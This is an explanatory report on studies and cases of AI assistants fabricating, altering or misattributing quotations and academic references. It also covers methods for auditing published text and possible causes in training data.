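The broadcasters' project teams rechecked every rating of "significant", which should have removed many false alarms. The EBU describes no similar check of answers rated "no issues", so overlooked errors are more likely to remain in the data. In its published method, the EBU also reports no measure of agreement between judges and doesn't explain how the judges handled translated quotations. A Finnish answer that quotes Donald Trump, for example, can't contain his exact words. The judges also worked for organisations that are campaigning for more control over how AI companies use their news. Hiding the assistants' names prevents favouritism between them but not a general bias against AI.

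### Why counting answers is different from counting quotations

The study counts answers rather than individual quotations. An answer with three invented quotations counts once, and so does an answer with nine correct quotations and one bad one. The 12% therefore isn't the share of quotations that were false, and it isn't comparable with the per-attempt error rate in a memory test that asks for one quotation at a time.

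Assistants that put more quotations in each answer have more chances to fail. If each quotation has a probability q of being false, and errors are independent, then for an answer with k quotations:

chance of at least one false quotation = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If each quotation has a 5% chance of failing, an answer with five quotations has a 23% chance of failing. The EBU did not publish the number of quotations per answer. But if Copilot's answers had one quotation each, and Gemini was equally accurate per quotation, Gemini's answers would have needed more than five quotations each to produce its 20% rate. The number of quotations could explain some of the gap between the two assistants, but probably not all of it.

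Counting false claims instead of answers that contain them can even reverse a ranking, as Wilde and colleagues' results for factual claims show. Grok 4.3 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.7 by answer, with at least one false claim in 42.9% of its answers compared with 41.1% for Claude. But Grok did better by claim. It made about 19 claims per answer, compared with Claude's 17, and an average of 3.6% of them were false, compared with 4.3% for Claude.

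Only 39% of the answers in the BBC/EBU study contained a direct quotation, so the rate of significant quotation problems is lower when calculated across all answers. That rate was 1.2% for Copilot, 4.1% for ChatGPT, 4.8% for Perplexity and 8.7% for Gemini. It is more useful than the rate among answers with quotations for estimating how often someone who asks about the news will see a badly misquoted source.

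Only the large differences between assistants are convincing. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 16% to 25% for Gemini and 2% to 8% for Copilot. The true intervals are wider because answers to the same question, or from the same broadcaster, tend to share errors. ChatGPT and Perplexity were practically tied.

### The errors by type

In one of the EBU's examples of fabricated quotations, Gemini applied the phrase "Putin's bridgehead in the EU" to Viktor Orbán without support from the page it cited. Gemini was answering the German broadcaster ZDF in German, so a wider search would need to include "Brückenkopf Putins in der EU" and its variants as well as the English translation.

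The evidence of fabrication is stronger in an answer about the Birmingham bin strike. Perplexity quoted the Unite union as calling the council's plans an "assault on wages and working conditions", and quoted a council spokesperson on measures to support affected employees. Neither quotation was in the cited articles, and the BBC could not find either one elsewhere. A press office might well issue a statement like the one attributed to the council, so a reader would have little reason to doubt it.

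The same answer misquoted Unite's general secretary, Sharon Graham. The BBC had reported her objection to "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity changed this to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation", keeping the figure but replacing most of the other words with synonyms or near-synonyms. The new wording would have been mostly acceptable as a paraphrase, although "compensation" is narrower than "mitigation", which could include measures other than money.

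This answer illustrates the problem of counting answers especially well, but the 12% doesn't include it. The published percentages cover only the core questions, and the BBC asked the Birmingham question in addition to those.

ChatGPT's version of Trudeau's remark, "stupid trade war", also counts as altered. Radio-Canada's evaluator had to look beyond the answer's links to suggest that the change came from paraphrasing in the press.

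When the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked ChatGPT about the minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States, it attributed Svyrydenko's words, "balanced and fair", to Zelensky. A program that only searched the cited article for the phrase would have missed the error, because the phrase does appear there. To catch it, the program would also have to identify the speaker in the article and compare that name with the one ChatGPT gave.

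### The BBC's first round

The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024 and published the results in February 2025. It asked the same four assistants 100 news questions, though it used different versions, including paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity. BBC journalists reviewed 362 answers and found eight quotations that the assistants had either altered or attributed to a BBC article that did not contain them. All the assistants except ChatGPT made at least one such error.

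The BBC divided the eight quotations with errors by the 62 answers that contained BBC quotations, and reported an error rate of 13%. Its foreword describes this as 13% of the quotations, which is wrong unless every answer contained exactly one. The 13% is an upper limit on both the share of quotations with errors and the share of answers with errors, because one answer could contain several quotations and several of the eight errors.

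This 13% can't be compared with the later 12% to judge whether assistants improved, because the first round counted any altered or missing BBC quotation, while the second counted answers with significant problems and included other sources. The first figure is also very imprecise. Even if the eight errors came from eight different answers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 23%. The EBU compares BBC results from the two rounds on other measures, but not on quotations. On overall accuracy, for example, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 31% to 25%.

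The first round's definition was stricter about small changes. After the singer Liam Payne died, his family said they would remember his "kind, funny and brave soul". Perplexity changed "funny" to "loving", added "always" and reversed the order of two other words. With four edits in about 20 words, the altered statement would pass many similarity cutoffs. Most of the changes are harmless, but the family did not call him loving in that sentence.

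The definition also did not cover genuine words credited to the wrong speaker. The BBC found such a case but discussed it separately, under opinions presented as facts. Perplexity said the Covid-19 inquiry's report had described Wales's early pandemic response as "passive, slow and disjointed". The words came from Kirsten Heaven, a lawyer for bereaved families, so they carry much less authority than an official finding.

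### Asking chatbots to find the source of a passage

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested search in chatbots by giving them a passage and asking where it came from. The test measures only whether the chatbot credits the right publication.

CJR's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024) tested ChatGPT's search tool on 200 passages, each from a different article, with ten articles from each of 20 publishers. The test used only passages whose source appeared in the first three results of a Google or Bing search. ChatGPT got the publisher, date or link at least partly wrong for 153 passages, and its answers expressed doubt only seven times. In one case, it misidentified a letter to the *Orlando Sentinel* as an article in *Time*.

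Forty of the passages came from publishers that blocked ChatGPT's search crawler, the program that collects web pages. The blocking can't explain most of the errors, because even if ChatGPT got all 40 wrong, it also failed on at least 113 of the other 160, or 71%. OpenAI called the study "an atypical test" and complained that the researchers had not shared their data before publication. The first objection is fair if the aim is to predict what ordinary users will see, but people sometimes paste a passage into a chatbot to find out where it came from.

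The Tow Center extended the test to eight search tools in CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025). It queried each tool about ten articles from each of 20 publishers, for a total of 1,600 queries. The researchers asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link, and scored whether the article, publisher and link were right. More than 60% of the answers were wrong. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT answered all 200 of its queries and got 134 wrong. Copilot declined more queries than it answered.

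A bad link could make an otherwise correct answer count as partly wrong. Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages, including some for articles it had identified correctly, so its 94% error rate overstates how often it confused one article with another. DeepSeek's result is clearer evidence of misattribution because it credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 passages.

The researchers ran each query only once in the 2025 test. In the earlier test, ChatGPT gave different answers when they repeated a question. When asked twice about the same passage from the *Washington Post*, it first credited the *New York Times* and then named the right paper, with a working link. A new version should repeat every query and report the average. To test quotations from public figures, it could use passages that quote a politician or scientist, and score attribution to the speaker separately from attribution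 to the publication.

### Newer audits

No newer test seems to report a separate error rate for quotations in news answers. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing its October 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those results describe the free assistants of mid-2025, and ChatGPT's free version had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by the time the study came out.

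Suzgun and colleagues tested six models in February 2026: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini. They asked 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day, in six languages. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right. Some questions were about exact quotations, but the researchers did not report results for those separately. Picking the right option is also easier than reproducing a sentence word for word.

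In a smaller test without the answer options, accuracy was about 16 points lower. Three language models graded these answers on whether they meant the same as the correct answer, and all three agreed on 95% of them. But this kind of grading can accept a quotation with the right meaning and the wrong words, so a test of quotations would also have to compare the wording.

The study's multiple-choice errors may still help explain why quotations fail. Over 70% of them came from missing the relevant information or finding a different source with different details. In one version of this problem, the model failed to find the article and used its general knowledge of the subject to construct what the speaker would plausibly have said. A search tool can therefore invent quotations just as a model working from memory can, but its links make them look more reliable.

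Models also did much worse when a question contained a false detail. Their accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, and the most vulnerable model accepted the invented detail 64% of the time. A tester could adapt this method to quotations by naming the wrong speaker, for example by asking why Zelensky called the minerals deal "balanced and fair". A good answer would correct the attribution before explaining the remark.

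Wilde and colleagues tested Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in May 2026, with web search available. GPT-5.5 had the lowest share of answers with a false claim, at 8.9%. They might have counted misquotations as false claims, but they do not report how many of the false claims were misquotations. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, does not score quotations separately either. Full Fact asked several leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

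A repeat of the BBC/EBU study would need many more answers to measure progress for each assistant. Detecting a fall from 12% to 8% takes about 880 answers with quotations in each round. If 39% of answers contain a quotation, each round would need about 2,260 answers per assistant, more than three times as many as the 2025 study collected. Errors that cluster by question or broadcaster would raise that number further. A program could extract the quotations and make the first comparison, leaving journalists to judge the mismatches and a random sample of the matches.

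## Counting false quotations in published books and news

Error rates from memory tests and source-based tests can't show what share of published quotations is false, because these tests measure only what a model writes. A writer has to choose a quotation before it reaches print, and editors may reword, check or cut it. Many published quotations also come from interviews and documents, without any help from a model.

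A simple calculation shows how much these steps matter. Let a be the share of quotations in a draft that came from a model, e the share of those that are false, and c the chance that a check removes a false one. If all the other quotations are genuine and the checks never remove a genuine one, then:

share of published quotations that are false = a × e × (1 − c) / (1 − a × e × c)

Suppose 40% of the model's quotations are false. If 20% of a draft's quotations come from the model and the checks catch 50% of the false ones, about 4.2% of the published quotations are false. If 5% come from the model and the checks catch 90% of the false ones, the figure is 0.2%.

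Academic references show a similar gap. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which 19.9% to 91.4% of model-generated references were invented or wrong. It estimates that invented references made up only 0.2% to 1.9% of all references in published papers and preprints. The two ranges have different denominators, since the second includes references that people found themselves.

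Writers also don't choose quotations at random. Someone looking for a line to support an argument may prefer an invented one, because the model wrote it to fit. A writer who knows the speaker's work well may drop anything that sounds odd. So e could be higher or lower among the quotations writers keep than in a laboratory test.

### Auditing a published text

To find the share directly, an auditor has to check the quotations in the published text.

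1. Keep a copy of the exact edition or web page.
2. List every quotation, including partial ones, with the page, the speaker and the cited source. If the text is too long to check in full, choose pages at random, not the ones that look suspicious.
3. Look for the words in the cited source, then elsewhere, and grade the evidence. For the author's own interviews, ask for the recordings or notes.
4. Send living speakers the exact words and the supposed source, and ask whether and where they said them.
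5. Record errors in the wording, the speaker and the source separately.
6. Ask the author for drafts and saved chats, and record the cause of each error as machine, human or unknown.

A speaker's answer is useful evidence but not always decisive, because people forget what they said and a politician may want to disown an embarrassing remark. A denial is much stronger evidence when the cited source doesn't contain the words either.

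Two auditors working independently can estimate how many false quotations they both missed. Suppose the first finds 18, the second finds 15, and 12 are on both lists, so together they have found 21. The second auditor found 12 of the first auditor's 18, or two-thirds. If the second auditor also found two-thirds of all the false quotations in the text, there are about 22 or 23 in total, and both auditors missed one or two. This estimate will be too low if both auditors tend to overlook the same convincing quotations.

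Separating machine errors from human ones is harder. Plagiarism Today's *AI and the Future of Lies* (2026) points out that human researchers leave notes for others to examine, while AI often doesn't. The best evidence is a saved chat where the false words first appear, or a draft history showing that a genuine quotation changed after a model edited the text. An author's explanation is weaker, because blaming the software may be less embarrassing than admitting they made up the quotation.

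Traces of a language model in a text can help show where a false quotation came from, but it is easy to read too much into them. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) mentions a book by the British commentator Matt Goodwin that appeared to contain nonexistent quotations and that cited some web addresses containing ChatGPT's name. Such an address suggests that someone got the link from ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT wrote the quotation. People also invent quotations on purpose. In WNYC Studios' *Big Tech Embraced Fakeness in 2025*, the journalist Craig Silverman describes a man in Maine who has spent about a decade posting made-up quotations from celebrities and politicians on pages he calls satire.

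### *The Future of Truth*

The best-documented case in a book is *The Future of Truth*, media entrepreneur Steven Rosenbaum's study of how AI affects truth. Ben Mullin of the *New York Times* emailed Rosenbaum to ask for the source of a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency, then phoned him on 17 May 2026, five days after publication. By the time Rosenbaum wrote *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (2026), 26 quotations had failed to hold up.

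The *Times* reviewed only parts of the book and found more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations. Its story, which the Miami Herald republished as *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, includes replies from four of the people quoted.

| Person quoted | What the check found | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, technology journalist | Swisher "never said that" | Fabricated quotation |
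| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist | Two quotations don't appear in the book by Barrett that Rosenbaum cited | Fabricated quotations |
| Meredith Broussard, New York University professor | The words are genuine, but come from a 2023 radio interview and not from the book *Artificial Unintelligence* | Wrong source |
| Lee McIntyre, Boston University research fellow | The first fragment is accurate, but McIntyre does not recall ever using a phrase in the second | Part genuine, part altered or fabricated |

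Barrett objected to the science as well as the wording. One quotation described how young people integrate "emotional and social signals", but Barrett said no signal is emotional or social in itself, because the brain gives signals that meaning. A psychologist who knew Barrett's work might have noticed the problem, but a general editor probably would not. McIntyre, by contrast, said the ideas matched his work and the doubtful phrase would have been acceptable as a paraphrase.

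Broussard's case is a sourcing error, like a genuine quotation with the wrong link, so an auditor should report it separately. Rosenbaum's total of 26 covers everything that failed, so it may include several such errors.

The published totals also differ. In November, the podcast notes *Steven Rosenbaum* (Harbinger, 2026) put the number of AI-fabricated quotations at about 20. This lower figure may leave out quotations that failed for other reasons, or it may be a rougher estimate.

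Neither total gives an error rate, which requires dividing by the number of quotations in the book. Rosenbaum says that the book has more than 400 citations, but dividing 26 by 400 to get 6.5% would use the wrong denominator. A citation may support a fact instead of a quotation, and a quotation from the author's own interviews may have no citation.

The manuscript had gone through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and Harbinger reports that about 30 people worked on it. According to Rosenbaum, the early AI errors were easy to catch because they came with dead links or false document numbers. The errors that remained after checking read convincingly.

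Rosenbaum used ChatGPT and Claude to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and disclosed this in the acknowledgements. He now says that AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. If so, some of the failures were genuine quotations that the AI altered. That doesn't explain the quotation attributed to Swisher, unless she had said something similar that the model rewrote. The tracked changes should show whether a quotation was already wrong when it entered the manuscript or was altered later.

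Rosenbaum took responsibility for the errors, paid for a page-by-page correction and published a revised edition. An audit of that edition would produce a different count.

### Newsletters, news sites and politicians

The Dutch freelancer Menno van den Bos investigated a newsletter by Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC who was then a Journalism and Society fellow at the publisher Mediahuis. Van den Bos found AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations in 15 of the newsletter's 53 posts (28%).

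One post about a special issue on the future of journalism attributed invented quotations to eight experts. CJR, which published the issue with Columbia University's Tow Center, reports that none of the eight appeared in the project and that van den Bos couldn't find the quotations anywhere else. One of the eight searched for the source of a remark about "immersive knowledge" that the post had attributed to her. Google's AI summary led her to someone else's speech, which quoted her on a different subject.

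Vandermeersch explained that he had summarised reports with AI tools and trusted the summaries. He also said that some of the quotations were his own interpretations of people's words and should have been paraphrased. Quotations invented in a summary would be AI errors that he failed to catch, whereas putting his own interpretations in quotation marks would be his own error. CJR objects that he couldn't have paraphrased words that never existed, which makes AI invention the more likely explanation for the eight experts. Mediahuis suspended him.

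Some websites invent the speakers too. In June 2026, Techdirt republished a complaint by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, about the website News-USA Today. Over two months, the site had quoted five EFF experts who do not exist. After EFF tried to contact the site, the site published another article that quoted a fictional executive director, "Jared Cohen". EFF suspects AI was the cause, but the site did not reply, so this remains uncertain.

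The usual definition of a false quotation requires a real person, so it excludes quotations from these invented speakers, even though the quotations misrepresent a real organisation. An auditor should therefore confirm that each speaker exists and holds the stated job before searching for the words, and should count fictional speakers separately.

Robert Kelchen, an academic, found an article on an obscure site that quoted him saying something he had never said. The article's author appears to be fictional. She appeared nowhere else online, and her biography seemed to claim a doctorate from a college that grants only master's degrees. Kelchen recommends setting a Google alert for one's own name, although he has found that the alerts miss some pages.

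In several other cases, the quotations were attributed to politicians. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI journalism mistakes* that a quotation from Canada's opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, in the *New York Times* was an AI-generated summary of his views. Fortune (2024) describes an earlier case in which quotations from Wyoming's governor and a local prosecutor in the *Cody Enterprise* seemed slightly off to CJ Baker, a reporter at the rival *Powell Tribune*. Baker then noticed almost robotic phrases in the *Enterprise*, and the ending of an article about a parade revealed that AI had been used. The *Enterprise*'s publisher and editor apologised.

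In most of these cases, someone with special knowledge, such as the person quoted or a rival reporter, noticed a problem. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and they probably overrepresent prominent writers and speakers, because more people read them closely.

Lists of incidents don't solve this problem. Tobitt's article, a running tracker for the trade publication Press Gazette, covers many kinds of AI failure in journalism, so its total number of entries would be a poor measure of false quotations. Of the five cases its introduction describes, one is a false quotation (Poilievre's), two involve fake authors, and two involve real writers who used AI in ways their publications did not accept.

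Trackers also count incidents, which is the wrong unit for counting false quotations. The OECD's *Nonfiction Book on AI Contains Fabricated Quotes Generated by AI Tools* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, treats Rosenbaum's whole book as one incident. An article with a single false quotation could also be one incident. *Ars Technica* retracted an article after finding invented quotations in it, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. In a note, the editor blamed an AI tool, which is useful evidence of the cause, but an incident count would not show how many quotations were false.

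### How researchers count invented references

False academic references are much easier to count than false quotations because large databases list published papers by title. Zhao and colleagues used these databases to check 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, a collection of mainly biomedical journal articles.

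Their program first searched for each title in an index built from the Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex databases, and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that probably weren't academic works and extracted the remaining titles more cleanly. After a second search, 1.54% of the references were still unmatched, so the researchers looked for these in Google Scholar.

The unmatched references included typing errors and obscure works as well as inventions. The unmatched rate was fairly stable through late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues treated the earlier rate as the level of ordinary error and counted only the excess. In simplified form:

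invented references ≈ unmatched references − (earlier unmatched rate × all references)

In August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections would contain 146,932 invented references from 2025. That number is less precise than it looks, because almost two-thirds of the August estimate came from PubMed Central, where the researchers checked only a random tenth of recent papers.

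The method estimates a total without showing which references a model invented. Some other change since 2022, rather than AI, could also explain the excess. But the excess was larger in fields where more abstracts showed signs of AI-assisted writing, which supports the researchers' explanation. They consider their total conservative because the method doesn't count references that pair a real title with other wrong details, or real papers that don't support the claims they are cited for.

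In the same study, an estimated 78.8% of invented references got past arXiv's moderators. Among bioRxiv preprints later published in journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published version. If editors were equally poor at catching false quotations, the value of c in the formula above would be only about 15% to 20%. Nobody knows whether they are, because references are easier to look up than quotations.

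Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the total) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. If false quotations follow the same pattern, an audit limited to notorious books and websites will miss most of them.

### What a count of quotations would need

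Zhao and colleagues point out that journalism has no equivalent of a citation index. Quotebank, a large collection of news quotations, can't serve as one because it stops in 2020 and records what newspapers printed rather than what people said.

To count false quotations, researchers could start with news articles that quote a named speech, parliamentary debate or press conference, and compare each quotation with the complete video and transcript. This would leave out private interviews, but it could detect altered and misattributed quotations as well as fabricated ones.

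The researchers would also need articles from before late 2022, from the same publications and about the same kinds of events. Journalists misquoted people long before chatbots existed, so only an increase since then could be evidence of AI's effect. But other changes could also cause an increase, such as cuts to copy-editing or greater use of automatic transcription. If editors kept drafts and saved chats, auditors could trace the cause in a sample of articles.

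Detecting an increase in false quotations would require a large sample. If 2% of quotations failed before 2022 and 3% fail now, researchers would need about 3,800 independent quotations from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. For an increase of only 0.3 percentage points, close to the figures for PubMed Central and arXiv references, they would need about 37,000 from each. Clustering within articles would raise both numbers.

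The record used for checking must also be free of false quotations. Google Scholar already lists nonexistent works that other papers have cited, and Zhao and colleagues accepted a title if there was consistent evidence that several papers had cited it. Their method could therefore count a nonexistent work as real. Searching the web for a quotation has the same weakness, since chatbots have repeated an invented quotation attributed to the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz after it appeared online. Checking against recordings, or against archives saved before the article appeared, avoids this problem.

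### Why readers rarely notice

Readers can't be expected to spot these errors by judging whether a sentence sounds like the speaker. 404 Media's *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures* describes a 2026 experiment based on *Question Time*, a BBC television programme where politicians and other guests answer audience questions. Steffen Herbold and colleagues gave guests' Wikipedia biographies to GPT-4 Turbo and told it to answer audience questions as 112 real speakers, in a conversational tone and about 200 words.

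A representative sample of 948 people in the UK then compared the imitations with the real answers. More than half rated the imitation as more authentic, and a clear majority found it more coherent and relevant. After learning that AI had written half the answers, only one or two participants said they had suspected it.

The comparison favoured the model. Herbold notes that the guests spoke off the cuff on camera, which can produce disjointed answers, while the model could draw on existing text. The result may therefore partly reflect a preference for polished writing. The gap might be smaller for newspaper quotations, which are shorter and often tidier than live speech. The study also used an older model.

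The results show that a plausible style is poor evidence that a quotation is genuine. Readers who prefer the smoother imitation may even doubt the real words. Because the researchers had asked for every imitation, the results don't measure how often a model invents quotations when someone wants real ones.

Harbinger advises opening every link an AI tool provides and confirming that the exact words are on the page. This check would have exposed the quotations credited to Barrett's book if the reader had a searchable copy, but it would not have helped with the anonymous DARPA researcher, because nobody uninvolved with the book could identify or question that person.

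## Tracing errors to the training data and training method

The cause of a false quotation is rarely clear from the quotation itself. Researchers suspect several sources of error in the training data, including quote aggregators, badly transcribed speech, facts that appear too rarely to learn, and invented quotations that other websites copy. To show that one of these causes false quotations, they would have to change or measure it in the training data and see a model's false quotations change with it. There is little such evidence for quotations. The best evidence comes from academic references, because matching a title with its authors is much like matching a sentence with its speaker, and databases make the answers easy to check.

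### Quote aggregators and Churchillian Drift

The British writer Nigel Rees coined the term *Churchillian Drift* for obscure people's remarks being credited to famous people. For example, "The heaviest cross I have to bear is the Cross of Lorraine" came from General Edward Louis Spears, Churchill's personal representative to the Free French, but people often credit it to Churchill. The line is a joke about Charles de Gaulle, whose Free French movement used that cross as its emblem.

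Quote aggregators can spread such mistakes widely by copying from one another. Pretraining then rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text. Suppose the Lorraine joke appears there 100 times with a name attached, 95 times with Churchill's and five times with Spears's. If p is the probability that the model gives to Churchill and the rest goes to Spears, the training penalty on those passages is:

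penalty = −95 × ln(p) − 5 × ln(1 − p)

The penalty is smallest when the model gives Churchill a probability of 95%, whoever made the joke. Sampling can widen the gap between Churchill and Spears. At a temperature of 0.7, Churchill's probability rises from 95% to about 98.5%, so the model would name Spears in roughly one answer in 70 instead of one in 20.

The evidence that models learn misattributed quotations from aggregator pages is indirect, and nobody seems to have traced a model's misattributions to those pages. Kalai and colleagues list copied errors among the causes of hallucination and cite several studies in which models reproduced mistakes from their training data. They add that post-training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions.

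Alternatively, a model that has memorized nothing about the Lorraine joke might still attribute it to Churchill because he is famous for witty remarks about the war. The drift would then happen inside the model, so removing aggregators from the training data would not fix it.

### Fragmented transcripts

Speech often loses its speakers on the way into a training collection. Consider this invented television debate:

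| Line | Speaker | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Presenter | Senator Ames, should the state close the plant? |
| 2 | Ames | Not until the workers have other jobs. |
| 3 | Presenter | Senator Brook? |
| 4 | Brook | I would close it tomorrow. |

Captions may record only the spoken words, without labelling the speakers. Suppose a cleaning program then deletes every line shorter than three words to remove menus and buttons. It also deletes line 3, which contains Brook's name. In the remaining text, Ames is the only person named and seems to give both answers. A model trained on this text becomes slightly more likely to credit Ames with "I would close it tomorrow".

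Developers also split long documents into passages of limited length. A cut after line 3 would leave Brook's answer at the start of a new passage, with no name nearby. A clip of the answer titled "Senator Ames debates the plant closure" would put the wrong name next to it.

Other features of the record could lead a model to change a quotation's wording. Niculae and colleagues' collection of Obama quotations contains about five overlapping versions of each passage, and a model might blend them. News articles put paraphrases beside direct quotations, which may be how Trudeau's "dumb" became "stupid".

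Transcripts can contain invented words before a language model trains on them. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues found that OpenAI's speech recognition system Whisper had made up content in transcripts of medical conversations. The study is direct evidence of bad transcripts, but their effect on a model's quotations remains a hypothesis. A developer could test it by training two copies of a small model on the same debates, one with speaker labels and one without, and then asking both who said what.

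### Facts that appear only once

A language model can make errors even if its training data is perfectly accurate. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a base model (one that has been through pretraining only) must have an error rate of about the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in its training data, which they call the *singleton rate*.

In a hypothetical set of ten training passages that each name the speaker of a remark, five credit the same line to Churchill, three credit another line to Einstein, and two credit one line each to two little-known ministers. Two of the ten passages contain a remark that appears only once, so the singleton rate, which is calculated over passages rather than distinct remarks, is 20%.

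The model may remember both ministers' lines perfectly. The singleton rate estimates how often the next question will be about a remark the model has never seen. This method goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. If a fifth of the passages so far contained remarks that appeared only once, about a fifth of future questions will probably concern new remarks. When nothing in a new remark reveals the speaker, the model can only guess or abstain.

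The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often answers the model rates as likely appear in the training data and how often they appear in the model's own output.

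Suppose s is 20%, every question has 999 wrong answers, N is 100 million and δ is zero. The floor is then 20% − 0.2% − 1.5%, or about 18.3%. With only ten training examples, the third term alone would exceed 100%, so the formula would give no useful floor. The ten passages above therefore illustrate only the singleton rate.

Quotations probably have a high singleton rate. Quotebank merged 235 million passages from the news into 178 million distinct quotations. The other 57 million passages were repeats, so at most 57 million quotations appeared more than once. At least 121 million appeared only once, which makes the singleton rate at least 51% of the 235 million passages. A training collection would have a different rate, since it also includes books, transcripts and copies of the same articles.

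But quotations don't fully meet the proof's assumption that each right answer is random and unrelated to the others, as with birthdays. The subject, language and style of a remark often give clues to the speaker, so a model's error rate can fall below the floor. A model can also avoid errors by abstaining, but δ is then large. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Post-training can teach a model to abstain, although common grading methods reward guessing.

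### What models remember of academic references

Studies of model-generated references support the idea that models make more errors on rare facts. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked the 100 results by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some wrong details, and 17 were invented.

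Niimi used citation counts as a stand-in for how often a paper appears in the training data. When the papers were real, references to highly cited ones were closer to the true record, with a correlation of 0.75 between similarity and the logarithm of the citation count. On Niimi's fitted curve, accuracy rose fastest at around 90 citations. Almost word-for-word recall began at 1,248 citations.

The higher figure is the lowest citation count in a cluster of near-perfect results, not a level above which references are safe. GPT-4.1 also made mistakes on papers with many more citations. For one with 19,612, it listed mostly correct authors but gave the wrong year and added "A Review and New Perspectives" to the title. Niimi suggests that the model had merged several papers with similar names. A model may similarly merge statements by a politician who makes the same promise in slightly different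 words at every rally.

GPT-4.1 got papers' titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than their co-authors or journal names, and its accuracy on publication years had no clear relationship with citation counts. Niimi's explanation is that people mention titles and first authors in many kinds of text, but rarely write out the other details except in reference lists. By analogy, a model may learn a famous phrase and the name that usually goes with it long before it learns the date or the occasion.

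Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Dreaming Up Authors*, giving three models the titles and years of 9,108 papers from eight fields and asking who wrote each one. They calculated the error rate by dividing the number of invented and missing names by the number of different names in the real and generated lists combined. If Ada, Ben and Cy wrote a paper and the model names Ada, Ben and Dee, two of the four names are errors, so the rate is 50%.

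Every model had an error rate above 98% for papers with no more than two citations. For the most cited papers, the rate fell to 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. After allowing for the field, year, title length and number of authors, each doubling of citations cut the odds of an error by about a third. The prompt didn't let the models abstain, so ordinary users might see fewer invented names. The closest evidence for quotations is ATTRIBENCH's finding that accuracy rises with the speaker's fame.

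GPT-4o did much better when it only had to choose the right author list from four. On papers with no more than two citations, it scored 79% after a correction for guessing. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model often has the information but fails to retrieve it. Some of this success may come from associating researchers with subjects, since the score dropped when a wrong list included a real collaborator of the first author, though it stayed far above chance. A multiple-choice test of quotations could therefore make a model look far more reliable than it is when it has to supply the name itself.

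### What later training changes

Post-training seems to have little effect on how well a model recalls references, though some kinds may harm it. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) checked 108,000 references from nine open models. When asked for 15 references at a time, the base version of Qwen3-30B got 32.5% of titles right, and the version trained to follow instructions got 34.4%.

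Models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse than ordinary versions of the same size. At 14 billion parameters, title accuracy was 10.9% for the reasoning version and 29.1% for the ordinary one. At 32 billion, the gap was much smaller, with 35.8% for the reasoning version and 40.2% for the ordinary one. Chen and colleagues write that the larger reasoning model trailed in every field, but in their table it scored slightly higher on authors. The comparison suggests that some reasoning training weakens factual recall, but it doesn't show which part of the training is responsible.

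Teaching a model new facts late in training can also increase hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which this training reduced hallucinations at first but later increased them.

The number of references requested in a prompt also affects accuracy. The base version of Qwen3-30B got 57.1% of titles right when Chen and colleagues asked for five references and 32.5% when they asked for fifteen. Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and then fell sharply. A tester who asks for many quotations in one prompt may see a similar drop and mistake it for a difference between models.

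### Familiar names

Developers train assistants to decline when they don't know the answer, and a familiar name can interfere with this. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes signals inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that are active by default and push the model towards declining. Other signals, which respond to familiar names, suppress these default signals. When a question is about an unknown person, the default signals stay active and the model declines.

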